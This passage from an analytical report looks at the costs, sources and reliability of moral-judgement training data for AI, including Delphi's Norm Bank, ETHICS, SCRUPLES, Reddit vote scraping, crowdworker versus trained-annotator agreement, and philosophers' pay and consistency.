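The last column of the table below is the reported number of entries divided by the number of versions that Jiang and colleagues describe. This assumes that every item appears once in each version.

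| Source | Format | Entries (reported) | Versions per item | Distinct items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Free-form | 971,620 | 4 | 243,000 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Yes/no | 477,514 | 2 | 239,000, presumably mostly the same rules |
| Moral Stories | Free-form | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| SCRUPLES | Comparison | 28,296 | 1 (assumed) | 28,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Free-form | 28,242 | 2 | 14,000 |
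| ETHICS, short commonsense texts | Free-form | 20,948 | 2 | 10,500 |
| Total | | 1,670,620 | | about 320,000 |

Social Chemistry 101 accounts for 87% of the entries. If each of its rules is counted only once, the 1.67 million entries contain about 320,000 distinct items, each appearing about five times on average. These items are not fully independent, because the 137 workers on Social Chemistry 101 usually wrote several rules for each situation.

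The repetition teaches a model to give the same verdict however someone phrases the question, and Jiang and colleagues varied the grammar and punctuation for the same reason. But the repetition adds no information about what people think, and if a worker misjudged an action, the mistake can appear six times.

Some conversions also attach a verdict to something that nobody judged. The worker who wrote about Mike described an acceptable thing to do after failing a test, and the version that leaves out the test has the same label. Leaving out the context is harmless for a trip to the gym, but some actions are acceptable only because of the circumstances. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, crowdworkers had marked whether posts were offensive or lewd. Jiang and colleagues reworded each post as the act of saying or posting it, and labelled the act "bad" if the post was either. Few people would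 object to that label for a racist post, but a dirty joke among friends isn't obviously wrong.

### The costs that remained

Because the team reused existing judgements, it had to pay for conversion, evaluation and computing but not for new labels. To convert the data, the team had to write the templates and the rules for reversing judgements, and classify about 1,000 verdict phrases as positive or negative. If this took one PhD student three months, at the $40,000 a year used earlier for student time, it cost $10,000, or 0.6 cents per entry.

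Three crowdworkers then judged whether each of the models' verdicts was plausible. Four sets of answers have human scores. If each set covered 1,000 examples in each of the two main formats, the crowdworkers made 24,000 judgements. At 5.3 cents each, the price in the earlier worked example, these would have cost about $1,300.

Training took about 72 hours on 32 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, or 2,304 core-hours. At an assumed $1 per core-hour, one run cost about $2,300. The team tested five learning rates and two batch sizes, and if all ten combinations ran to the end, the computing cost about $23,000. On these assumptions, the whole project cost at most about $34,000, excluding other staff time and smaller experiments. Social Chemistry 101 alone had cost an estimated $169,000 to $338,000. Jiang and colleagues kept their costs low by reusing judgements that earlier projects had already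 paid for.

### What the extra entries bought

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% matches the average of its human-evaluation scores on the data set aside for tuning, which were 91.2% on free-form questions and 94.3% on yes/no questions. The average on the separate test data was 93.0%, so tuning does not seem to have inflated the result. The sizes of the training and test portions are also consistent with keeping all versions of an item in the same portion, which would mean that Delphi wasn't simply recognising reworded training entries.

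Delphi's free-form score depends heavily on how the labels are grouped. When the options were good, bad and "discretionary" (a matter of personal choice), Delphi matched the crowd's label 80.4% of the time. When the team merged "good" with "discretionary", the score rose to 93.5%. A model that always gave the most common answer would have scored 40.6% with three labels and 66.1% with two.

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt, 75.2% with three and 82.8% with thirty. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-3.5 at 79.4% and GPT-4 at 79.5%, both without examples. All of these models are now old.

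The gaps are weak evidence for the value of having as many as 1.7 million entries, because Delphi had trained on entries with the same sources, wording and answer options as the test, while GPT-3 had seen thirty at most. GPT-3's 60.2% without examples appears to come from automatic marking. On that marking, Delphi averaged 95.8% and GPT-3 with thirty examples about 76%, so thirty examples were enough to raise GPT-3's score by about 15 points.

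An experiment that varied the amount of training data gives better evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained T5-large, a smaller model than the one behind Delphi, on six portions of the data, from 0.1% to all of it. Accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the entries and 93.2% with all of them. The smallest portion contains about 1,400 entries. If each came from a different rule, those rules would have cost roughly $800 to $1,600 at the estimated price of a rule in Social Chemistry 101. The full set of rules cost about 200 times as much, and the error rate fell by about half, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

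Whether this was good value depends on where the remaining errors are. Most of the test covers everyday behaviour, and a model already trained on a lot of web text probably needed few examples to learn that people consider it rude to ignore a friend. The gains on unusual situations could be much larger than the gain in the overall score.

Variety mattered as well as size. In another experiment, the team trained a model only on simple entries such as "speaking", which made up about 7% of the training data, and it scored 87.1%. A model trained on a random 1% of the data, which mixed simple entries with qualified ones such as "speaking loudly in a library", scored 89.7%. A builder with a small budget would probably do better to pay for actions in varied circumstances than for more actions without context.

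Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations and changed the details to see whether the verdicts changed appropriately. Delphi was right on 88.7%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. Both models rated mowing the lawn late at night as unacceptable, but only Delphi rated it as acceptable for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. This test is better evidence that the training generalised, although the sample is small and the researchers chose the cases.

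### Votes from "Am I the Asshole"

Reusing a dataset still depends on someone having paid for its judgements earlier, but readers of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" give their judgements without pay. People post a conflict from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. Replies usually include a standard abbreviation for the verdict, such as YTA for "you're the asshole" or NTA for "not the asshole", so a program can collect both the situations and the votes.

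Hendrycks and colleagues took about 11,000 long scenarios for ETHICS from this forum. They required at least 100 votes on each post and 95% agreement, except for a separate set of posts on which voters divided evenly. The 11,000 scenarios therefore received at least 1.1 million votes in total, more than all the paid judgements in the rest of ETHICS.

A rule this strict is affordable only because nobody paid to have the posts written or labelled. A builder can discard nine out of ten and lose only some computing time.

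*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used the same forum and kept the disagreement among voters. The dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 votes. Voters could blame the anecdote's author, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author said "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesman and shut the door on him, and all seven voters thought the author was not in the wrong.

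Lourie and colleagues collected the votes by searching direct replies for the abbreviations and for phrases with the same meaning. If a reply contained two verdicts, the program took the first unless a word such as "but" suggested a change of mind. People sometimes edit their posts after reading the replies, and the edits could reveal the result, so the team used the original text that a forum bot had saved.

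The researchers checked the program by labelling 625 posts and 625 comments themselves. About 56% of the posts and 21% of the comments were unusable, for instance because they had been deleted, and the filters almost always removed the right ones. Extraction of the verdicts averaged 92% on F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections. The checking was cheap, but extracting free votes from comments carries a small risk of error that recording clicks on a form would not.

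#### What the votes would have cost

An average anecdote in SCRUPLES is about 400 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes a little over a minute and a half, so paying someone $15 an hour to read it, plus a 20% platform fee, would cost 49 cents. At that price, the 626,714 votes would have cost about $310,000. If the texts behind the ETHICS scenarios were of similar length, their 1.1 million votes would have cost about $540,000, ten times the grant for the whole dataset.

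These sums overstate what the votes are worth, because someone paying for votes would have spread them more evenly across the anecdotes. Some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others, and half have eight or fewer. Even with eight randomly chosen voters, the margin of error on a 60–40 split is 34 percentage points.

Forum voters aren't a random sample either. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Voters can also scroll past the reply box to read other people's comments before replying, and may then follow the majority. This makes 95% agreement among 100 forum voters weaker evidence than the same agreement among 100 people who answered separately.

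The forum also determines what people judge. Posts are mostly about partners, relatives, friends and roommates, and readers hear only the author's side. This may partly explain why 54.4% of the votes in one portion of SCRUPLES blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the author. Voters decide who is to blame in a quarrel, which differs from deciding whether an action was wrong, because two people can both act badly while one deserves most of the blame.

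#### How much a model can learn from divided votes

When voters disagree, no model can predict every vote. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of a perfect predictor, one given the true split of opinion on each anecdote but not the individual votes. They treated the votes on each anecdote as random draws from an unknown true split, and the splits as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions. They fitted this distribution to the vote counts, then averaged the predictor's expected score over the splits that are plausible given the votes. The result is an estimated ceiling on any model's score.

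In simulations, this method came within 3.1% of the true F1 ceiling with only three annotators per item, and within 0.6% with vote counts like those on the forum. A few labels per item are therefore enough to estimate how predictable a whole dataset is, although three labels give little information about any single case. The method assumes that voters are independent and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions are doubtful on a forum where people see each other's comments and controversial posts may attract more replies.

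For SCRUPLES, the highest achievable F1 across the five verdicts was estimated at 0.71. Humans scored 0.49, and the best language models of the time scored about 0.30. The team also paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of short actions from the anecdotes, with five workers per pair. All five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On these comparisons, the best model scored 0.78, close to the human score of 0.80.

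Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble following the long stories rather than making the moral judgements. This seems plausible, and models have become much better at reading long texts, so the low scores are a weak reason to avoid forum stories now. The short comparisons were also fairly cheap. The paper describes 10,000 pairs, and five labels for each would cost about $2,700 at 5.3 cents a label. The Norm Bank has 28,296 comparisons from the same source, which would raise the cost to about $7,500 if each is a separate pair.

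Keeping the individual votes also helped in training. Models trained on the full distribution of votes, which the forum supplies for free, predicted the split of opinion slightly better in most versions of the experiment than models trained on the majority verdict alone.

### Volunteers on a website

A third method is to build a website that people want to use. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, which asks visitors what a self-driving car should do in an accident. The builder pays for the site rather than for each answer. If a site cost $100,000, a million answers would cost 10 cents each, and ten million would cost one cent each.

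Unlike a forum scraper, the builder of such a site chooses the questions and can show them to visitors without other people's answers. But the builder can't choose who visits, and the questions have to be interesting enough for strangers to answer unpaid. Crash dilemmas are, but a question like whether to tip cashiers in grocery stores probably wouldn't attract many answers.

Volunteers can supply situations as well as verdicts. The public sent more than four million queries to the online demonstration of Delphi, far more situations than any of the four datasets contains. The queries had no human labels, and collecting five for each at 5.3 cents a label would cost about $1.1 million. Many of the queries were probably duplicates or attempts to trick the model.

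### Are these moral judgements, and whose?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. They cite three of Delphi's outputs: that it's "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is a medical matter; that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule; and that cleaning a toilet with a national flag is indefensible, which they class as political.

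These examples are Delphi's answers rather than entries in the Norm Bank, so they are indirect evidence about the data. Delphi could have produced them by generalising from what it had learned about harm or respect. Still, the objection is plausible, because most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and colleagues designed to cover social norms in general.

In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues say they included both moral norms and social conventions because work in moral psychology argues that there is no coherent line between them. This is a reasonable defence of entries about rudeness or dress, but not of the soy milk entry, since a rule about allergies is neither a moral norm nor a convention. A user who wanted to remove such entries could pay people to sort them. One label for each of the 320,000 distinct items would cost about $17,000, compared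 with $89,000 for all 1.67 million entries, including repeats.

Talat and colleagues also found no evidence for the original claim that the dataset was diverse. Where the source datasets reported demographics, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Delphi's developers largely concede this in the journal version, which describes the judgements as coming mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of US participants.

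A deeper disagreement is about whether we can learn what is right by combining ordinary people's judgements. Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and they argue that morality has no equivalent. Jiang and colleagues reply that they only aim to describe what people think. They base their method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. They accept his later view that principles of justice must also correct those patterns.

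This reply works for the dataset, whose labels can be read descriptively, but less well for Delphi. A system that tells a user "you shouldn't" is giving advice, whatever its builders intended. The comparison with the ox also makes the data seem more reliable than it is, because most rules in Social Chemistry 101 were each broken down by only one person, so errors could not cancel out across a crowd.

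The objection about sampling is harder to answer. Talat and colleagues point out that a model trained on the Norm Bank can be trusted in general only if the situations in the Norm Bank are representative of all those that call for moral judgement, and nobody has shown that they are. Many of the situations come from Reddit, and "Am I the Asshole" contributes to SCRUPLES, Social Chemistry 101 and, through its norms, Moral Stories, so merging these datasets adds less variety than their different names suggest. Jiang and colleagues' defence of including conventions doesn't address this problem. But Talat and colleagues also say they don't know what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so the same objection applies to datasets whose builders paid for every label.

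## Comparisons of crowdworkers and trained annotators on the same texts

Dataset builders deciding whether to pay for training have little direct evidence that trained annotators produce better moral labels than crowdworkers. In the closest comparison, students with about 25 hours of practice agreed with each other only slightly more than students with one hour did.

Most of this research uses *moral foundations theory*, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few basic intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People give these different weights, so two readers may notice different moral concerns in the same text. Annotators who use the theory mark which concerns a text expresses, not whether anyone acted wrongly, so the findings apply only partly to labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong".

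### News articles coded with more and less training

*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of American students who coded political news articles. Each student read a whole article, chose the moral foundation that stood out most, and then chose a second. They also coded up to four people or organisations in the article.

All the annotators first took an online course of about an hour and had to pass its comprehension checks. The least-trained group had no other training. Three research assistants also went to weekly one-hour meetings for two academic quarters. The best-trained students took a seminar on the theory and practised coding for about 2.5 hours a week over ten weeks. They also had more reason to care, because they were going to present the work at a conference.

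The training hours and articles per person in the table are calculated, assuming ten-week quarters for the middle group's hours. The other figures are reported.

| | Most training | Medium training | Least training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 3 | 225 |
| Coding practice | about 25 hours, plus a seminar | about 21 hours | 1 hour |
| Reward | Course credit | Not stated | Course credit |
| Different articles | 413 | 374 | 40 |
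| Articles coded per person | 185 | 303 | 8 |
| Alpha, main foundation | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Alpha, main or second foundation | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Kappa, main foundation | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Kappa, people and organisations | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Even the best-trained students' agreement fell far short of an alpha of 0.8, the usual standard. Weber and colleagues show the choices of one representative pair from that group, who picked the same main foundation for 53 of 126 articles. When one of them picked authority, the other picked fairness more than twice as often as authority.

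Weber and colleagues conclude that training makes no substantial difference. The alpha figures are consistent with this, but on people and organisations the best-trained students had more than twice the kappa of the least-trained, although the gain was small and from a very low base. The study also can't isolate the effect of training, since the groups came from two universities and had different motives, and the middle group had only three members. The groups annotated articles drawn at random from a shared pool, so their texts were similar but mostly not identical. The least-trained group were also students rather than crowdworkers.

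Pairs of students agreed more when an article's vocabulary was less varied, when they felt confident, and when they had similar political views. Weber and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is informative about the text and the reader. It probably is, but all their predictors together explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement, so most of that variation could still come from carelessness or confusion.

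### A simpler task for the crowd

The team then switched from having people classify whole articles to having them highlight passages. Each coder received one foundation per article and highlighted any passage related to it. Training consisted of written instructions and a few short videos. A new group of 227 students did the task first, followed by 557 crowdworkers on Prolific. The crowdworkers earned about four times what the team would have paid on Mechanical Turk, though the paper gives no amount.

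To measure agreement, the researchers compared the words in each highlight with those in everyone else's highlights on the same article. A care highlight, for example, counted as a match if it resembled other care highlights more than those for any other foundation. With five foundations, guessing would match about 20% of the time. The students' highlights matched 23% to 35% of the time, depending on the foundation, and the crowdworkers' matched 22% to 31%. Both groups' highlights matched clearly more often than those in 100 simulated sets of random highlights.

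Weber and colleagues call this acceptable agreement, which seems generous. Beating random highlights is a low standard, and the students worked on 20 articles that earlier coders had agreed on relatively well. The results show that crowdworkers can produce a usable signal in bulk, but no highly trained group did the highlighting task, so it is unclear whether crowdworkers do it as well as trained annotators would.

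*The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, also used crowdworkers' labels to build a word list, but based it on a different theory of morality. The list outperformed earlier word lists in most of ten tests. Because it differed from them in both theory and labels, the results are little evidence of whether crowdworkers or trained annotators should do the labelling.

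Weber has also argued, according to UC Santa Barbara, that too much training can be counterproductive, because moral intuitions are quick and training makes people choose deliberately. This is a good argument if the labels are meant to record ordinary readers' reactions, but a poor one if the builder wants people to apply a definition consistently, because they must first be taught the definition.

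### Can several crowdworkers replace one trained annotator?

The usual argument for crowdwork is that several cheap labels can match one expensive label. *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (Snow et al., 2008) made this argument famous by comparing Mechanical Turk labels with experts' labels on five language tasks. For rating the emotions in news headlines, about four crowd labels per item matched one expert.

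Suppose each text has one correct label out of two, and each worker chooses it 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three workers is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five workers and about 90% for nine.

Now suppose the workers share a blind spot, perhaps because they all have the same prejudice. Each is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the situations, but only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth. The average worker is still right 70% of the time.

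| Workers voting | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 or more | nearly 100% | about 80% |

If most workers misjudge the same fifth of situations, adding more workers cannot raise the accuracy of the majority vote above about 80%. The extra labels also make the errors harder to spot, because the wrong answer wins by a large majority in those situations.

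Voting has a different problem with contested situations. If a population splits 60 to 40 over whether an action is wrong, a majority vote among five randomly chosen people will give the minority's verdict 32% of the time. A much larger group would nearly always give the majority's verdict, but there may still be no agreed correct label.

Trained annotators can also overlook the same things, and their training may be the cause. In the earlier studies that Weber and colleagues reviewed, small teams often reported agreement above 0.7. In one, three undergraduates coded 40 scenes from children's television, with an alpha between 0.73 and 1.00 depending on the foundation. But coders in such studies often discuss difficult cases, and some are co-authors of the paper. Weber and colleagues suspect that these coders adapt to each other and to the results the team expects. Their own online course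 kept coders more independent, which they think is a major reason those coders agreed less.

That may be right, but the morals in children's television are also much plainer than those in political news, which Weber and colleagues describe as a worst case. Either way, high agreement within a small team that discusses its judgements is weaker evidence of reliability than the same agreement among people who have never met.

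### Crowdworkers and experts on misogynistic tweets

A more recent test involved labelling hate speech, which raises similar problems. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets sent to public figures who had agreed to take part. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted 15 others into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". The workers spent about 15 seconds on each tweet.

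Two members of the research team produced the expert labels by independently labelling 14,000 tweets, and a third, a legal scholar who works on discrimination and free speech, settled the final labels. The team kept all 50 tweets labelled as hateful and added 90 of the others. If the two researchers worked as fast as the crowd, their reading took about 111 hours. At $15 an hour, this would cost about $1,700, or $33 for each hateful tweet they found, excluding the legal scholar's time.

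On the first 15 tweets, the average worker matched the expert label 64% of the time. Someone who clicked "not hate speech" every time would have done equally well, since the experts had put 90 of the 140 tweets in that category. Workers flagged 36% of tweets on average, almost exactly the experts' proportion, but they often chose different tweets. They still did better than random flagging at that rate, which would have matched the experts only 54% of the time.

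The workers also disagreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.15. More detailed instructions and examples in the second round raised it only to 0.16, and alpha for the specific types of hate speech was 0.09. When the experts had labelled a tweet as a threat or violent abuse, the workers chose that category in 9 of 38 cases.

In the first round, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts 70% of the time, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%. If workers' mistakes correlate with their political views, the mistakes aren't independent, and a majority vote will reflect the politics of whoever took the task. The gap doesn't prove that left-leaning workers were better judges, because they may have shared more of the experts' assumptions. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that their expert labels aren't the final truth about hate speech.

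#### Whose judgement the worker gives

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled. Most put the task instructions ahead of their own views, partly because a requester who disliked their answers could refuse to pay. One said requesters "are not looking for my opinion". Another admitted that being in a bad mood about oversensitive people could change their answer.

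Requesters often want workers to follow the instructions when labelling hate speech, but doing so is a serious problem in a dataset meant to record moral opinion. A worker who guesses the requester's moral views isn't giving an independent judgement, and agreement between workers would then partly measure how easy those views are to guess.

A questionnaire gave less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Workers who scored higher on "moral integrity", a measure of wanting to act on one's principles, matched the experts less often (a correlation of −0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching expert labels requires workers to suppress their own values. But these workers also flagged more tweets as hateful, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for doing so.

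Dataset builders can raise agreement without training anyone by changing the question. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers gave more consistent labels when they predicted what most other workers would say. This is cheap, but the labels then record workers' beliefs about public opinion, as when workers on Social Chemistry 101 guessed how many people would accept a rule.

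The hate speech results generalise best to projects in which people apply a detailed scheme. The researchers had adapted the categories, and the third annotator had studied the subject professionally, which gave them an authority on how to apply the categories that nobody has on whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The tweets also concerned only seven people and lacked context, which all nine interviewed workers mentioned as a difficulty. The study is a good reason not to assume that a crowd's vote will match expert labels on a subjective task, but its 64% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for moral judgements in general.

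### Three corpora built with different labour

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) built the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* from 35,108 tweets, each labelled for moral foundations by at least three trained annotators. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus also used trained annotators. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a weighted word list, came from the Prolific highlighting task, which used crowdworkers.

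Skorski and Landowska (2025) analysed all three in *Beyond Human Judgment*. The figures below are theirs, except for the two calculated rows. Their tweet count is slightly lower than the original. They measure agreement with PABAK, a version of kappa that ignores how common each answer is.

| | Twitter Corpus | Reddit Corpus | Extended Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 trained | 6 trained | 654 crowd |
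| Texts | 33,686 tweets | 17,885 comments | 54,867 news segments |
| Annotations | 128,454 | 61,226 | 73,001 |
| Annotations per person (calculated) | 5,585 | 10,204 | 112 |
| Annotations per text (calculated) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Agreement on care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Agreement on loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Agreement on authority | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
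| Agreement on sanctity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on any moral content | 0.34 | 0.38 | Not meaningful |

The trained annotators agreed more on every foundation, and on the Reddit comments each produced about 90 times as many annotations as the average crowdworker. The two groups also did different tasks, so training can't be credited with the whole difference in agreement. Trained annotators saw a short post and marked each category that applied. Crowdworkers read long news articles, looked for one assigned foundation and highlighted passages of their choice. Two crowdworkers could notice the same moral concern in an article and highlight different sentences, and leaving a sentence unhighlighted didn't mean they had considered it and decided against it. For the same reason, the dictionary has no useful figure for agreement on "any moral content".

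The output figures have the same weakness. Each tweet annotation covered a list of categories, while each crowdworker's highlight covered only one. The crowdworkers also had a fixed assignment of 20 articles, so their low output reflects the project's design rather than their speed.

PABAK can also make annotations look more reliable than they are. With two possible answers, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so the score of 0.71 for care in the Twitter Corpus means that annotators gave the same answer about 86% of the time. Like raw agreement, it can therefore be high simply because a foundation is rare. On the simpler question of whether a text had any moral content, the trained annotators agreed only 67% of the time for Twitter and 69% for Reddit.

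Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average trained annotator missed between 41% and 59% of the texts that expressed a given foundation, depending on which of the five it was, compared with 55% to 61% for the average crowdworker. Crowdworkers also had more false positives, marking a foundation as present in 14% to 16% of the texts that lacked it, compared with 4% to 13% for trained annotators. The Reddit labels for sanctity have the highest agreement in the table, 0.83, but the average annotator still missed an estimated 55% of the comments that expressed it.

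These error rates come from a statistical model rather than a separate answer key. The model estimates each text's true label and each annotator's reliability together, giving more weight to annotators whose answers fit the overall pattern. It assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong and that their mistakes are independent given the true label. If everyone on a team mislabels the same kind of text, the model will tend to estimate their answer as the true label and leave the shared mistake out of their error rates.

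### When training pays for itself

None of these comparisons gives enough information about pay to calculate what each group's labels cost, but an example with assumed prices shows what the difference depends on. Suppose each label takes 15 seconds, about the time workers spent on the misogyny tweets. A crowdworker on $15 an hour, with a 20% platform fee, costs 7.5 cents per label. A trained annotator on $18 an hour, the top wage in *Annotator in the Loop*, costs the same if there is no agency fee or supervision. The only difference is then the training, which costs $450 per person for 25 hours at that wage.

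| Labels made by each trained person | Training cost per label | Total cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| 185 (as in the best-trained student group) | $2.43 | $2.51 |
| 5,585 (as in the Twitter Corpus) | 8.1 cents | 15.6 cents |
| 10,204 (as in the Reddit Corpus) | 4.4 cents | 11.9 cents |

If each person makes only 185 labels, the price of one trained label would buy 33 crowd labels, so training is very hard to justify unless the crowd shares a bias that training would remove. At the Twitter Corpus's volume, a trained label costs about as much as two crowd labels. Three crowdworkers who are each right 70% of the time would together reach 78% accuracy for 22.5 cents, so a trained annotator who is right 80% of the time would be cheaper and more accurate.

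Short courses can be expensive too. At $15 an hour, the one-hour course that Weber and colleagues gave the least-trained students would have cost $1.84 per article, because each student coded only about eight. A dataset builder who wants cheap labels from people who know the task therefore needs to keep the same people working for a long time. They can be crowdworkers rather than employees, as they were for Social Chemistry 101.

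## Philosophers as annotators: surveys, experiments and expert-written datasets

Philosophers already have training when they start annotating, so dataset builders pay for it through the hourly rate. Companies recruiting philosophy graduates for AI data work mostly advertise fairly modest rates of $20 to $75 an hour, or 33 cents to $1.25 for a one-minute verdict. It is less clear what builders get for the extra money, because philosophers disagree about famous cases, and the order in which they read the cases affects their verdicts about as much as it affects other people's.

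### What philosophers earn for AI data work

There is little evidence on pay, and almost all of it comes from job notices. In *Philosophy PhD*, Mercor, a company that matches experts with AI laboratories, offers $25 to $60 an hour for writing difficult philosophy questions. Each question needs one correct answer, nine subtly wrong ones and a step-by-step solution. In *PhD Student / Graduate*, Mercor offers humanities PhDs $40 to $45 an hour to write prompts and model answers.

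Other recruiters offer similar hourly rates. micro1's *Philosophy Expert* lists $30 to $75 for people with an advanced degree, and Aligned Labs, which was looking for 40 philosophers with PhDs, gives $40 to $60 as its usual range. Built In's *Philosophy Expertise Sought for AI Training* is open to people with a bachelor's degree and lists $20 to $40. Invisible's *Philosophy Specialist* has the widest range, $8 to $65, depending on experience and location. The last column below is calculated from the hourly rates.

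| Notice | Hourly pay | Pay for a one-minute verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | $8–$65 | $0.13–$1.08 |
| Built In | $20–$40 | $0.33–$0.67 |
| Mercor, philosophy questions | $25–$60 | $0.42–$1.00 |
| micro1 | $30–$75 | $0.50–$1.25 |
| Mercor, prompts and answers | $40–$45 | $0.67–$0.75 |
| Aligned Labs | $40–$60 | $0.67–$1.00 |

A reasoned analysis that takes an hour usually costs $20 to $75, based on advertised hourly rates rather than records of payment. Most of the notices are undated, so they can't show whether rates rose between 2025 and 2026. The rates also exclude the recruiter's margin. If that were a third of the worker's pay, like Prolific's academic fee, a one-minute verdict at $40 an hour would cost 89 cents instead of 67.

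Philosophers seem to be cheap by the standards of expert data work. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor claims to pay its experts an average of $86 an hour, and that it offered finance specialists as much as $150. The rates compare better with what philosophy graduates ordinarily earn. According to Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), people with a bachelor's degree in philosophy or religion earn a median of $65,000 a year, or about $31 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. However, contractors usually get no paid leave or health insurance.

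#### Time costs more than expertise

A ten-second label from a crowdworker paid $15 an hour costs 5 cents, including a 20% platform fee, and a one-minute label costs 30 cents. The same labels from a philosopher paid $40 an hour cost 11 cents and 67 cents, a little over twice as much. An hour-long analysis by the philosopher costs 800 times as much as the crowdworker's ten-second label, mainly because it takes 360 times as long.

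Records of how fast philosophers work are even scarcer than records of their pay, so any estimate of throughput has to assume a speed. The ETHICS dataset needed up to 700,000 judgements. Philosophers paid $40 an hour could have supplied them for about $78,000 at ten seconds per judgement, or $467,000 at a minute per judgement. The higher figure is more than eight times the grant that paid for the dataset. A team of 53 philosophers working ten hours a week would have needed about four weeks at the faster speed and 22 weeks at the slower one.

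The faster schedule is affordable, but it would waste most of the expertise the builder was paying for. Any advantage philosophers have over other people presumably comes from thinking a case through, and nobody can do much of that in ten seconds.

### How far philosophers agree

The best evidence on agreement among philosophers comes from a 2020 survey of nearly 1,800 of them, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. The survey included two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. About 63% of philosophers favoured diverting it and 13% were opposed. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. About 22% favoured pushing him and 56% were opposed. In both cases, the rest were undecided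 or gave some other answer.

With those answers excluded, philosophers split 83 to 17 on the switch and 72 to 28 on the footbridge. Two of these philosophers picked at random would give the same verdict about 72% of the time on the switch (0.83² + 0.17²) and 60% of the time on the footbridge, compared with 50% by chance.

Philosophers are even more divided on moral theory. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which focuses on character, while 32% chose deontology and 31% chose consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Respondents could choose more than one theory. A builder who hires three or four philosophers could easily end up with mostly consequentialists or no consequentialists, and this might affect the labels on difficult cases.

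These figures probably understate how often philosophers agree in general, since trolley cases are famous because they are hard. On easier questions, such as whether it is wrong to run a blender at 5am while the neighbours are asleep, most philosophers would probably agree. But experts add little on easy cases, because crowd workers already get them right.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the cases

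Disagreement among philosophers would matter less if each held a stable view. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether they do by asking people to judge pairs of hypothetical cases and varying which case came first. The participants were more than 300 philosophers and two larger comparison groups, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some pairs contrasted harming someone as a means with harming them as a side effect, which is roughly the difference between the footbridge and switch cases.

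The order affected the verdicts by a similar amount in all three groups, and it also affected the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may judge flipping the switch more harshly to stay consistent, and then adopt a general rule that fits both answers.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that giving philosophers time to reflect didn't reduce the order effects. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, to test whether philosophers had answered too quickly to use their training. Familiarity with the trolley problem and self-reported expertise on the issue didn't reduce the effects either. Philosophers also changed their answers when the same outcomes were described as lives saved or as lives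 lost, and again they did no better than other academics.

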